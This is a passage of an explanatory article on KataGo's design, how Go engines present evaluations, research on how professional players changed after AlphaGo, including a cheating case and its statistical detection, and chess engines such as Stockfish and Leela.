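AlphaZero used the same search length for every move. For most of its training, KataGo instead ran up to 1,000 simulations on a random quarter of the moves and up to 200 on the rest, and it trained only on positions that had the long search. The part of the network that proposes moves needs long searches, because a short search rarely differs much from the network's first choice. Since each game has only one result, the part that predicts the winner needs many games. The mix averages at most 400 simulations per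 move, so KataGo can play about five games in the time two would take with long searches throughout.

**Forced visits.** Wu noticed that when AlphaZero's random noise turned up a good move, the move could still look bad after its first visit, and the search would then drop it. KataGo therefore gives every move it has tried at the root of the tree a minimum number of visits:

minimum visits = √(2 × P × N)

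P is the move's probability after noise is added, and N is the total number of visits so far. When P is 1 percent and N is 600, the minimum is about 3.5 visits. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra visits before training to keep the network from learning to recommend them.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network combines information only from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. But the right move in a ko fight in one corner can depend on threats in another. At several places in KataGo's network, Wu added a step that calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and passes them to every point.

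KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move. KataGo never uses this prediction in play. Training on it only gives the network more to learn from each position.

KataGo's inputs include liberties, ladders and groups that are certain to survive, much like the hand-made inputs that AlphaGo Zero had dropped, but KataGo learns without human games.

To measure each change, Wu trained versions without it for about two days and estimated how much more training they needed to reach the same strength:

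| Change removed | Training needed |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | 1.65 times as much |
| Information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go knowledge | 1.55 |
| Long and short searches | 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forced visits | 1.25 |

KataGo's main run took 19 days on no more than 28 GPUs. This came to about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo, which is the basis for the reported fifty-fold reduction in computation. KataGo's finished network was slightly stronger than ELF's, winning between 60 and 64 percent of games in each of three 400-game matches. Wu estimated that KataGo used at least ten times less computation than Leela Zero.

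The factors in the table multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspected that the short test runs understated the gains, because several of the changes became more valuable as training continued, and he attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering. He lacked the thousands of chips needed to repeat DeepMind's or Facebook's training, so the fifty-fold figure compares whole projects and does not show exactly how much his methods contributed.

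### What a user sees

A player who opens a game in an interface such as Lizzie or KaTrain sees several candidate moves marked on the board, each with a few numbers. An example from the documentation for KataGo shows what they mean. Black has two extra stones, each side has played one move near the lower right corner, and it is White's turn. After 500 visits, KataGo reports four moves:

| White's move | Network's probability | Visits | Black's win rate | Black's lead in points |
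|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 89.3% | 495 | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| D4 | 2.2% | 2 | 93.7% | 12.3 |
| Q16 | 0.7% | 1 | 93.9% | 13.0 |
| D16 | 0.6% | 1 | 93.5% | 12.1 |

The letters and numbers are board coordinates. The win rates and leads here are Black's, so White wants them low. Q5 is clearly the best of the four moves, and playing D4 instead would lose White about 4 points.

The visit counts show how far to trust these estimates. KataGo examined Q5 hundreds of times and D4 only twice, so its evaluation of D4 is little more than the network's initial estimate. Someone reviewing a game in which White played D4 could enter that move and let the engine search from there. KataGo also gives the line of play it expects after each move, which for Q5 runs to eleven moves. This line is often the most useful part for a player because it can show why a tempting reply fails.

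The engines do not explain these numbers in words, and they can give wrong evaluations with high confidence in some positions, such as those where a group of stones forms a closed loop.

### What "8 points ahead" means

KataGo's score estimate originally meant the average final margin if KataGo played both sides from the current position. In the Life in 19x19 forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, emerus complained that weaker players took this for a count of territory. "White is ahead by 3 points on move 6" makes little sense as a count, because neither side has secure territory by then. Other members replied that players have always used points to express a position's value, including its potential.

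The more technical problem is that an average can be badly misleading. A participant in another forum thread, *Score mean versus probability*, gives the example of a player who wins by 50 points if they can kill a large group and loses by 2 if they cannot. If the attack works one time in ten, the average margin is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2 = +3.2 points, although the player loses nine games out of ten.

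In the discussion that emerus started, Wu offered to replace the average with the number of points needed to make the game even. In the example of the large group, the player needs about 2 extra points, so the estimate becomes −2, which agrees with the low win rate. KataGo introduced this estimate, called the lead, in version 1.3. It still reports the old average too. In the position with White to move at Q5, the average is 10.4 points and the lead is 8.2.

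Even a well-defined lead can be hard to explain from the position on the board. In the same discussion, participants examined a professional game from November 2019. Uberdude, a 4 dan amateur, roughly counted the likely territory after move 41 as 31 points for Black and 27.5 for White, including komi, which put Black 3.5 points ahead. KataGo estimated that White was about 8 points ahead. Another participant, xela, concluded that KataGo placed a high value on White's potential on the right side and in the corner that was still open. A player can learn something from this estimate about how much such potential is worth, but has to work out the reason without the engine's help. White eventually won by half a point after several changes of fortune.

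### Why points are easier to learn from than win rates

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen argue that the win rate suits the engine better than the student. A move that loses one point might lower the win rate by 5 percent early in the game and by 50 percent late in it. In the opening, one point rarely decides the game because both players will still make many mistakes. Near the end, the same point can turn a half-point win into a half-point loss.

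Someone who reviews a game by looking for the biggest drops in win rate will find too many endgame mistakes and miss larger ones in the opening. The problem is clearest in handicap games, where Black may start far ahead and lose a point or two every few moves while the win rate stays above 90 percent. When the lead runs out, the win rate collapses, and the last small mistake looks like the one that lost the game. The score estimate would have shown the lead shrinking all along.

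Strong players also think in points already, since they compare moves by how much each one gains. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen base their argument on how the numbers behave and how players think, and did not test whether students who use score estimates improve faster. The win rate is still useful for decisions about risk, because a player who is 2 points behind needs to know whether enough of the game is left to catch up.

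### Measuring a single move

The score estimate gives a simple measure of a move, which Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call its effect:

effect = score estimate after the move − score estimate before it

Both estimates are from the point of view of the player who moves. If Black is ahead by 2.0 points and plays a move that reduces the lead to 0.5, the move's effect is −1.5 points. A perfect move has an effect of about zero, because the estimate before the move already assumes good play. In one online game between strong players, the average effect was about −0.65 points per move for each side.

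This average depends on the kind of game as well as the player's skill, so it is not a reliable grade for the player on its own. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen report that professionals can lose 0.6 points per move or more in a game full of fighting, while intermediate amateurs may lose only 0.4 in a quiet game. The amateurs lose fewer points because they face easier decisions, even though they are much weaker players.

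Their remedy is to measure how much is at stake on each move. The cost of passing is the difference between the score estimate for the current position and the estimate if the player skips the turn. An engine does not need this number to play, so the analysis has to add an imaginary pass and evaluate the position again, which doubles the work. The difference is about 12 points on an empty board. In a quiet game it falls steadily, usually dropping below 7 in the endgame and reaching zero when no points are left to gain. A sudden rise shows that a player has to answer a threat.

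If the points a player would have lost by passing, added up over every turn, come to 1,000 and the player's actual moves secured 950 of them, the performance is 95 percent. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also suggest a warning light for beginners that shows when passing would lose many points but not where the danger is, so the learner still has to look for it.

### The gap between first choice and search

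For every position, an engine can give both the network's immediate move probabilities and the distribution of visits after a search. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen compare these to a person's intuition and step-by-step reasoning, and call the difference between them the search gap. A perfect network would have no gap, since a search could not improve on its first choice. The size of the gap is therefore a rough test of a network's strength that does not need an opponent.

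The simplest version is the hit rate, the share of positions in which the search ends up choosing the network's first choice. They measured it for four KataGo networks on four games. The larger networks had 40 blocks of layers and the smaller ones 20, and each size had an early and a final version:

| Game | 20 blocks, early | 20 blocks, final | 40 blocks, early | 40 blocks, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
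| "Ear-reddening" game, 1846 | 61% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, game two, 2016 | 56% | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| Meijin title match, 2019 | 53% | 58% | 54% | 61% |
| Amateur kyu game, 2020 | 59% | 57% | 64% | 61% |

In the three games between strong players, the final 40-block network has the highest hit rate, as expected. But in the amateur game, the final network of each size did worse than the early one. The differences are also small. In AlphaGo's game, the best network matched the search in 123 of 212 positions and the worst in 118. Four games are too few to show whether a gap of five positions is more than chance, especially since neighbouring positions in a game are so alike. The hit rate also depends on the length of the search, because a search of only a few visits will nearly always agree with the network.

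To avoid the problem of similar positions, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen took one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs and analysed it with 100,000 visits. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two whole sets of probabilities instead of only the top moves:

D = Σ p(x) ln (p(x) / π(x))

Here p(x) is the network's probability for move x and π(x) is that move's share of the visits. If the two agree completely, D is zero. If the network gives two moves 60 and 40 percent and the search gives them 20 and 80 percent, D is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. The final 40-block network had a smaller average divergence than an early 20-block one. This supports the idea better than the four games do, although the final network's largest divergences were more extreme.

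Both measures compare an engine with itself. A network and its search can select the same bad move, because the search uses that network to evaluate positions. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) instead tested the program on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver had found perfect play.

### An engine that imitates weaker players

In 2024, Wu added a network to KataGo that predicts human moves. It learned from many human games, and the user can choose the rank it imitates, from 20 kyu (a beginner) to 9 dan. Other settings make it imitate the opening style of amateurs from before AlphaZero, or of professionals from a chosen year between 1800 and 2023.

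The release notes for KataGo show its predictions of how players of three ranks would move in one position. At 20 kyu, the most likely move follows the opponent's last stone. At 1 dan, the likely moves attack the shape of White's stones. At 9 dan, the predicted move targets a precise weak point, and ordinary analysis confirms that it is one of the best moves. The predictions are less reliable for the top ranks because strong players look ahead and the network does not.

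Unlike a list of the best moves, this can show a 5 kyu player whether a mistake is typical of their rank and which move a player a few ranks stronger would probably find. Learners can also practise against an opponent of roughly their own level that makes human mistakes. In 2025 the interface KaTrain added opponents based on this network, including the historical professionals.

AlphaGo's first network also learned to imitate human players, but DeepMind used imitation as a step towards beating them. KataGo offers it as a feature in its own right. One setting makes the superhuman engine play like a 5 kyu amateur, which does nothing to help it win. This is the clearest example of a Go engine designed around its users' needs.

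### KataGo in 2026

Developers have also continued to make KataGo stronger. In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* described it as the strongest publicly available Go program. Training its networks had by then taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as the run in Wu's paper. A stronger analysis engine is generally more useful, since players want it to be right about difficult fights.

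Since November 2020, volunteers have supplied KataGo's self-play games, as they did for Leela Zero. According to its training site, 1,520 people have contributed more than 106 million training games. Far fewer contribute in a given week (62 in one recent week), and a few people produce most of the games.

The largest recent change came in July 2026, when version 1.17 introduced networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer can relate any point on the board to any other within a single layer. Wu's whole-board averages had the same purpose in 2019. The developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. In September they reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers, so further gains were likely.

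Players got the improvement almost immediately. In August, the online analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that its servers had switched to the strongest new network, with the same number of simulations per move and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. KaTrain included the updated engine in a free download the same month.

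## What human Go players learned from engines, and what it cost them

From late 2017, professionals could use a free engine to analyze any position. Several teams have since used engines to evaluate human games from before and after that point, and found that players improved, mostly in the opening. The openings they play have also become more alike. It is much harder to establish whether players understand the game better.

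### Did players need to see the evaluations?

For a year and a half after the match in Seoul, players could study AlphaGo's moves but had no engine of that strength to question. Shin and colleagues used this delay to test whether moves alone were enough to learn from. They collected 30,995 official games that 357 Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020, about 1.36 million moves in all. For every move they calculated

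gap = V(engine's move) − V(player's move)

where V is the player's win rate after the move, according to Leela Zero. If the engine's choice would leave the player with a 54 percent chance of winning and the player's own choice leaves 51 percent, the gap is 3 percentage points. A player who finds the engine's move has a gap of zero. The average was 3.5 points, but half of all moves had a gap below 1.7, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the average.

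The gap was small in the first moves, largest in the middle of the game and smaller again near the end. Shin and colleagues suggest that positions get harder once the stones begin to interact, and easier again when few reasonable moves remain.

The gap between professionals and the engine barely changed in the 19 months after the match. It narrowed clearly after Leela Zero's release in October 2017, but only in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, professionals were no closer to the engine than before AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned little from seeing an engine's moves but a good deal from seeing its evaluations.

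Shin and colleagues used players in military service as a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in service play at most one tournament a month, and the researchers assume that these players have neither the time nor the hardware to study with an engine. The table shows how much more the gap changed for players outside the military than for those in it. A negative number means that players outside the military improved more.

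| Period | Difference in the change, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From the Lee match to Leela Zero | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| After Leela Zero | −0.278 | 0.094 |

Military service alone does not seem to explain the result. Shin and colleagues ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before any engine could have helped, and found no significant difference. The psychologists Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, accept the comparison as evidence that AI drove the improvement.

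It is good evidence that access to engines helped, but much weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves did not help. The first estimate's 95 percent interval runs from −0.34 to +0.18, which is wide enough to include the later effect of −0.278. The two periods also differ in ways other than access to engines. By 2018, players had studied the new style for longer and had more examples of it, including Master's online games and AlphaGo's games against itself.

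Fan Hui may be an exception to the rule that players needed open engines. He said that his private games against AlphaGo made him see Go "completely differently", and Wired reported that his world ranking then rose steeply, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. But unlike spectators, Fan could try a move against AlphaGo and see its reply, which is much closer to using an analysis engine than to reading a game record.

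### Better openings

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, covered more countries but only the first 30 moves of each game. They again used Leela Zero as the standard, this time for 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They date the change to February 2017, when Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated Leela, the predecessor of Leela Zero. They regard the updated program as the first public engine to surpass the best humans.

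Before that date, professionals' opening moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30 percent. The improvement was gradual, with move quality rising by about 0.12 points a quarter after the release, compared with 0.007 before it. The number of moves that lost 10 points or more fell by a third, and the largest single drop in a game shrank by about a fifth.

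Nobody recorded which professionals used an engine, so Choi and colleagues had no control group and instead compared groups that probably used engines to different degrees. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, a difference that had not appeared before the release. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had apparently taken less interest in AlphaGo. A new version of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than any professional, had no visible effect when it came out in 2015, which suggests that extra practice against a computer had not caused the improvement.

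Master is harder to rule out. It beat many of the world's best players only weeks before the Leela update, so professionals who merely copied its moves would have started to improve at about the same time. The timing is also disputed, as Choi and colleagues see quality rise straight after February 2017, whereas Shin and colleagues see little change until October. This disagreement makes the exact role of Leela Zero less certain, although it may come from the samples, since one covers the first 30 moves worldwide and the other the first 50 in Korea.

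Both teams find that the gains are concentrated early in the game. Choi and colleagues found that the younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves, but 0.050 over the first 180. If the younger players had gained nothing extra after move 30, the 180-move average would have been 0.034. The difference implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points a move after move 30, a tenth of the gain in the opening.

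The longest study of move quality appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2023. Minkyu Shin, the lead author of the Korean study, and three other researchers analyzed 5.8 million moves from tournament games between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, KataGo ran 10,000 simulations for each move. The quality of human decisions stayed almost level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's wins in 2016 and 2017.

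The flat line is surprising because professionals changed their openings many times in those decades. Either the changes were fashions that made nobody stronger, or a comparison with KataGo does not measure the ways in which they helped.

Shin's team also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that no earlier recorded game contained. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. Novelty rose sharply after 2017. Novel moves were worse on average than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but better afterwards.

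The index does not distinguish moves that players invented from moves they copied from an engine. If a player finds an unfamiliar move in Leela Zero's analysis and plays it in a tournament, the move is new to the human record. KataGo, which learned the game in a similar way, will probably also rate it highly. Copying could therefore produce high-quality new moves that look like a burst of creativity.

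### Fewer kinds of opening

The convergence in play is clearest in joseki, the standard corner sequences. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021 in *The dual edges of AI*. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board and looked only at the quarter where the first fight took place.

Before 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of the total each year. The share of the top four then rose to as much as 37 percent. The most popular pattern of the new era had hardly ever appeared before, and soon accounted for 18.7 percent on its own. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration equal to the sum of the squared shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. One divided by the index gives the number of equally common patterns that would produce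 the same value, so variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 patterns to about 20.

Convergence went furthest among the strongest players. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because engines do not explain their choices, so it takes a very good player to see how to continue from an engine's pattern. Top players may also prepare more thoroughly.

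Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, comes to a different conclusion from a much longer record. He used 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, and measured the variety of the first two moves:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of games that begin with each pair of moves. If players use eight openings equally often, the diversity is 8, and if one of the eight dominates, it is closer to 1. Diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before the Lee match, and rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. Beheim links the long decline to the player community's change from many small groups into a few large ones. He also found that the difference between each year's openings and those of the year before spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its earlier level, so he calls the influence of AI modest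 and short-lived.

The two results are compatible. The first two moves mostly decide which point each player takes in an empty corner. The new patterns concern what happens in the corners afterwards, so a measure of two moves cannot detect them. A "short-lived" period of change can also have lasting results. If everyone adopts a new opening in 2018 and keeps it, the difference between one year and the next returns to normal in 2020, even though nobody has gone back to the old one. Beheim's evidence therefore shows that the period of rapid change was short, but it is of little help in judging whether the results lasted.

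He found the same spike and decline in moves 3 to 5, and no new families of openings in the first 50 moves. He is right that professionals in the early 1930s experimented far more radically with their first moves than anyone has since AlphaGo. His data also show that the decline in variety did not begin with engines.

Play can become more novel and less varied at the same time, because the PNAS study compares each game with all earlier games, while the concentration measures compare games from the same year. If a hundred players adopt the same unfamiliar corner pattern, their play is both new and uniform. Players can also combine the same few corner patterns into whole-board positions that have never occurred before.

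### More of the board left unsettled

Changes in middle-game style are harder to measure than changes in openings, which are easy to count. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) attempt it in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* by measuring what they call strategic tension, which is high when many groups and areas are unsettled and depend on each other.

The calculation starts from KataGo's prediction of who will own each point. It divides the board into groups of stones and contested zones, which are empty areas without a clear owner. A program then places an extra stone at random and records how the predicted ownership of each group and zone shifts. After five such trials, it gives every pair that includes at least one group a weight:

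w = F(d) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts in ownership of the two members of the pair, so the weight is large if their ownership tends to change together. F(d) reduces the weight of pairs that are far apart. E₁ and E₂ depend on the groups' liberties and the size of the zone.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, and it grows as more parts of the board become strongly connected. If two groups affect each other with weight 0.5 and all other weights are zero, the tension is 0.5. If three groups all affect each other with that weight, it is 1.

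Cerioli and colleagues applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. General improvement cannot easily explain the rise, because tension is lower among higher-ranked amateurs, who avoid many of the tangled fights that beginners create. Professionals since 2016 are also closer to engines on this measure than earlier professionals were.

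The early start of the change is a problem for the idea in the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with the first Monte Carlo programs, such as Crazy Stone. But in 2008 Crazy Stone still needed seven or eight handicap stones to beat a 4 dan professional, so the best players had little reason to imitate it, and something other than these programs probably began the change. The mix of players in the archive also changed over the period, because it combines Japanese title matches with international tournaments, several of which started only in the late 1980s or the 1990s. AlphaGo and its successors may have strengthened an existing trend.

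The measure also depends on KataGo's estimate of what is settled. Leela Zero gave broadly similar ownership predictions in 50 test positions, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one engine. The two programs could still share errors.

### Imitation or understanding

All the studies of move quality judge human moves by an engine's evaluations, which is reasonable because engines are much stronger than any person. A memorised good move is still a good move, but a player who has memorised an engine's choice scores a perfect gap of zero even without knowing why it works, so the scores cannot distinguish memory from understanding.

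Much of the evidence suggests that players improved by memorising engine moves. The improvement is largest in the opening, where the same positions recur and preparation pays off. Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals became about 3 percentage points more likely than older ones to choose the engine's first choice, but only about 2 points more likely to choose any of its top five suggestions. As they argue, this shows that players learned from engines, but memorising the top move would produce the same pattern. In their study of corner patterns, they found that players now spend less time on those moves and more on the later part of the game, where they have to think for themselves.

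A player who had learned general principles should also do better once the prepared moves run out. In the Korean data, play after that point did not improve, and in the international data it improved very little. Cerioli and colleagues counted mistakes of more than 3 points in games since 2016 that were still close. Professionals made almost none in the first 40 moves, but they made one on roughly 5 to 10 percent of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on close to 15 percent between moves 170 and 190.

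Two findings count against a purely sceptical reading. Shin's team tested memorisation in the PNAS study and concluded that it could not fully explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the new moves. The rise in tension also means that the middle game may have become harder. If it has, players have improved even though their average loss per move is unchanged. Nobody has yet compared old and new games at equal levels of difficulty, which would be the natural way to settle this.

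Agreement with engines does not always come from copying, either, because human players had been moving slowly towards the same moves by themselves. In an analysis of three centuries of human games, a program similar to AlphaGo Zero agreed with the players more and more often as the games became more recent. This rise began long before any such program existed and became much steeper in 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, which cites the analysis, offers the hypothesis that people copy AI's solutions and then keep them.

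Strong players disagree about what studying with an engine teaches. The forum user towforce (2026), in the thread *Article*, quotes interviews from Michelle Kim's February 2026 report on the profession for MIT Technology Review. One leading woman professional describes AI as thinking "in a higher dimension", and according to the report, even top players do not understand all of its moves. Some critics go further, as the title of Nuñez's *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026) suggests. An engine's move often looks obvious once it is on the screen, so a player can mistake recognising it for being able to find it.

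An amateur dan player took the opposite view in a discussion on the website of the essayist Henrik Karlsson. He thinks people get a poor impression from casual players, who look for drops in the win rate and repeat the engine's move. He cites Michael Redmond, the 9 dan who commentated on the Lee match, as an example of better practice. In his online broadcasts, Redmond follows an engine's suggestions deep into their variations and relates them to similar positions from his own experience.

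Both descriptions can be accurate, because players can use the same software in either way. On present evidence, professionals have clearly learned better openings, and probably some of the ideas behind them. There is only weak evidence that they have become better at finding good moves in unfamiliar positions.

### A professional's study

Before engines, professionals studied old games, read books and met in groups to discuss new ideas. After a game, the players and their friends would replay it and argue about its turning point. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, who topped the world rankings in 2020, has said engines made such discussion "almost meaningless". In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, he says he has used an engine since 2017. He looks at its suggestions, studies the win rate of each move and tries to predict what his opponents will play in the opening.

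Training with KataGo is now a daily routine, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of Kim's report. Players try to reproduce the engine's moves instead of developing their own style. Shin's moves match AI's 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. Even Shin plays something other than the engine's choice more than 60 percent of the time, and many of those moves may be nearly as good. An engine's network, choosing a move without any search, also often disagrees with the result of a longer search, so no one who relies on intuition can match the engine every time. The difference between Shin and the average doesn't show that he copies more, because he is stronger and would find more of the best moves even if he had never used an engine. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin still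 needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by two games to one in 2026.

Professionals have a competitive reason to prepare the same way. An unusual opening loses points against an opponent who has memorised the engine's answer to it, so a professional who avoids the standard patterns because of personal taste may start each game slightly behind. Players can still differ later in the game, once they are past the moves they memorised.

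### Who gained access

Strong opponents and study partners used to be scarce. High-ranked players discussed new ideas with each other, and players outside those circles saw the results only in tournament games. A free engine now gives a low-ranked professional, or an amateur in a country without professionals, better advice than even the world champion could get before engines.

Choi and colleagues find that the gap in opening quality narrowed. The weakest professionals reduced their losses by up to 49.3 percent and the top tenth by up to 44.8 percent. The difference is modest, and the weaker group had more mistakes to remove. But the strongest players changed their corner patterns the most. The two results measure different things, since a player can gain a lot from avoiding bad openings without adopting the newest ones.

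Age divided players more clearly than skill did. Professionals under 27 won 53.1 percent of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. Some of that rise would be expected as young players mature and older ones decline. After controlling for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated the extra advantage at 2.4 percentage points. Better average move quality in the first 30 moves accounted for only about 19 percent of that advantage, so most of it has some other explanation.

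Women may have benefited in particular, because they can train with an engine at home without being invited to a study group of top players, most of whom are men. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) notes that in 2022 Choi Jeong, then the world's strongest female player, became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. One player's success cannot show that engines were the cause. Researchers would have to compare how much men and women of similar strength improved after 2017, which the results for age and skill do not show.

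### Cheating

The same engines make cheating easy. In September 2020 a 13-year-old Korean professional used one during a game against a leading player. They were playing in the round of 32 of a tournament that had $175,000 in prize money and had moved online because of the pandemic. Her extraordinary play started a debate on internet forums, and she confessed that November.

Shin and colleagues used the case to test whether their gap could detect cheating. They took the first 50 moves of each of her 52 professional games:

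| | Game with engine help | Her other 51 games |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.02 | 2.35 |
| Median gap | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 4.30 |

The typical move was only slightly better than usual, as the medians show. The engine mainly removed the large mistakes. Shin and colleagues found the difference in averages statistically significant and proposed it as one possible criterion in investigations.

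The test would be a dangerous criterion on its own, because it shows only that her moves in this game were better on average than her other moves. An investigator also needs to know how often an honest game looks this good. If her moves are independent of each other, the average gap over 50 moves should vary between honest games with a standard deviation of about 0.61 points (4.30 divided by the square root of 50). The game with engine help was therefore about 2.2 standard deviations better than normal, and roughly one honest game in 70 would match it by luck.

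The database includes about 5,000 official games a year by Korean professionals, or 10,000 individual performances. If all the players resembled her, a threshold at this level would flag around 140 honest performances a year. The real number could be higher, since stronger players have smaller gaps.

Honest preparation makes cheating harder to detect, because professionals memorise engine openings and so improve most in the 50 moves that the test examines. A cautious cheat can also limit engine use to the two or three moves that decide the game. A few perfect moves in difficult positions would hardly change the average, and strong players sometimes find such moves on their own.

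Statistics can give officials a reason to look more closely, but only a confession settled this case. Preventing cheating is more reliable. Shin and colleagues point out that the player would have struggled to use an engine in a room full of people watching her.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. The South Korean news agency Yonhap gave his reason in its interview headline, "Unable to Win over AI Go Players" (listed in the online bibliography *‘AlphaGo’ directory*). Lee said that even if he became the best player in the world again, AI would be above him.

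Most professionals did not draw that conclusion and kept competing with each other, much as chess players had after Deep Blue. Lee was also past the age at which players adapted most readily to engines, although that was not the reason he gave.

In Kim's 2026 report, Lee describes a different loss. "I learned Go as an art," he says in the passage that towforce quotes, and he compares playing AI's moves to copying from an answer key. In his view, Go has become "a mind sport". In his 2024 essay, he welcomed how much students could learn from games played by AI. The two opinions are hard to reconcile entirely, but they concern different things. Better training can make players stronger and still take away what Lee valued, which was working out for himself how the game should be played.

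Measuring move quality cannot settle that complaint. Beheim makes the related point that engines recommend moves regardless of whether people find them elegant or exciting, or how tiring it is to play that way. Players who want to win have little choice but to follow the engines' advice in the opening, whatever they think of the result.

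## Engines as research tools in chess and other games

Chess players had been studying with engines for about two decades when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The match brought the practice to Go, where earlier engines had been too weak, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero gave researchers new ways to study chess.

### Studying chess with a computer before AlphaZero

In the late 1980s, professionals began using ChessBase, a searchable database of games, to prepare for opponents. Home-computer engines such as Fritz followed in the early 1990s. A player could look up what an opponent usually played and then use an engine to search for a better reply.

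In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov called this advanced chess. The match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

According to *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022), all elite players now prepare with engines, so the engines' top moves are common knowledge, and playing them often leads to a draw.

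Ismail also uses engines, mainly Stockfish, to evaluate 1.57 billion chess moves. For each game, he adds up the expected points a player lost through mistakes. A total of 1 is equivalent to losing a won game. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 points per game and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.3. Some of this gap is due to preparation, since only Carlsen could study with engines.

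Judging from chess, players adopt an engine once it is strong enough and runs on a computer they own. Deep Blue was strong enough but did not run on players' own computers, and the same was later true of AlphaGo.

### What AlphaZero changed

In June 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) described Stockfish's evaluation as a set of rules written by human experts. It scored positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. That September, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network called an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). The network's first layer adds up a set of weights for each piece on its square. A move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine can usually adjust the old total instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate millions of positions per second. By 2024, Stockfish's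 developers had removed the hand-written rules altogether.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) credit AlphaZero with inspiring the use of neural networks in most current engines, including Stockfish. This is clearly right for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, but only partly right for Stockfish. AlphaZero had shown that a learned evaluation could beat a hand-written one, but Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and adopted NNUE, a network design very different from AlphaZero's that the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had devised for shogi in 2018.

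AlphaZero also affected how people play. Zahavy and colleagues cite research by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta on AlphaZero's influence on professionals' style. People who studied its games noticed, for example, how it used the pawns near the edges of the board, a habit that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) mention in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so players who wanted this kind of evaluation of their own positions had to use Leela, and later Stockfish.

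Developers still compete to build the strongest engine. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. This design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than it was with an older network of similar size. Versions of Leela with the new design won three Top Chess Engine Championship events ahead of Stockfish. The same design set a record for predicting the moves of ordinary players, so building stronger engines and understanding people are not always competing goals.

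### Testing new rules

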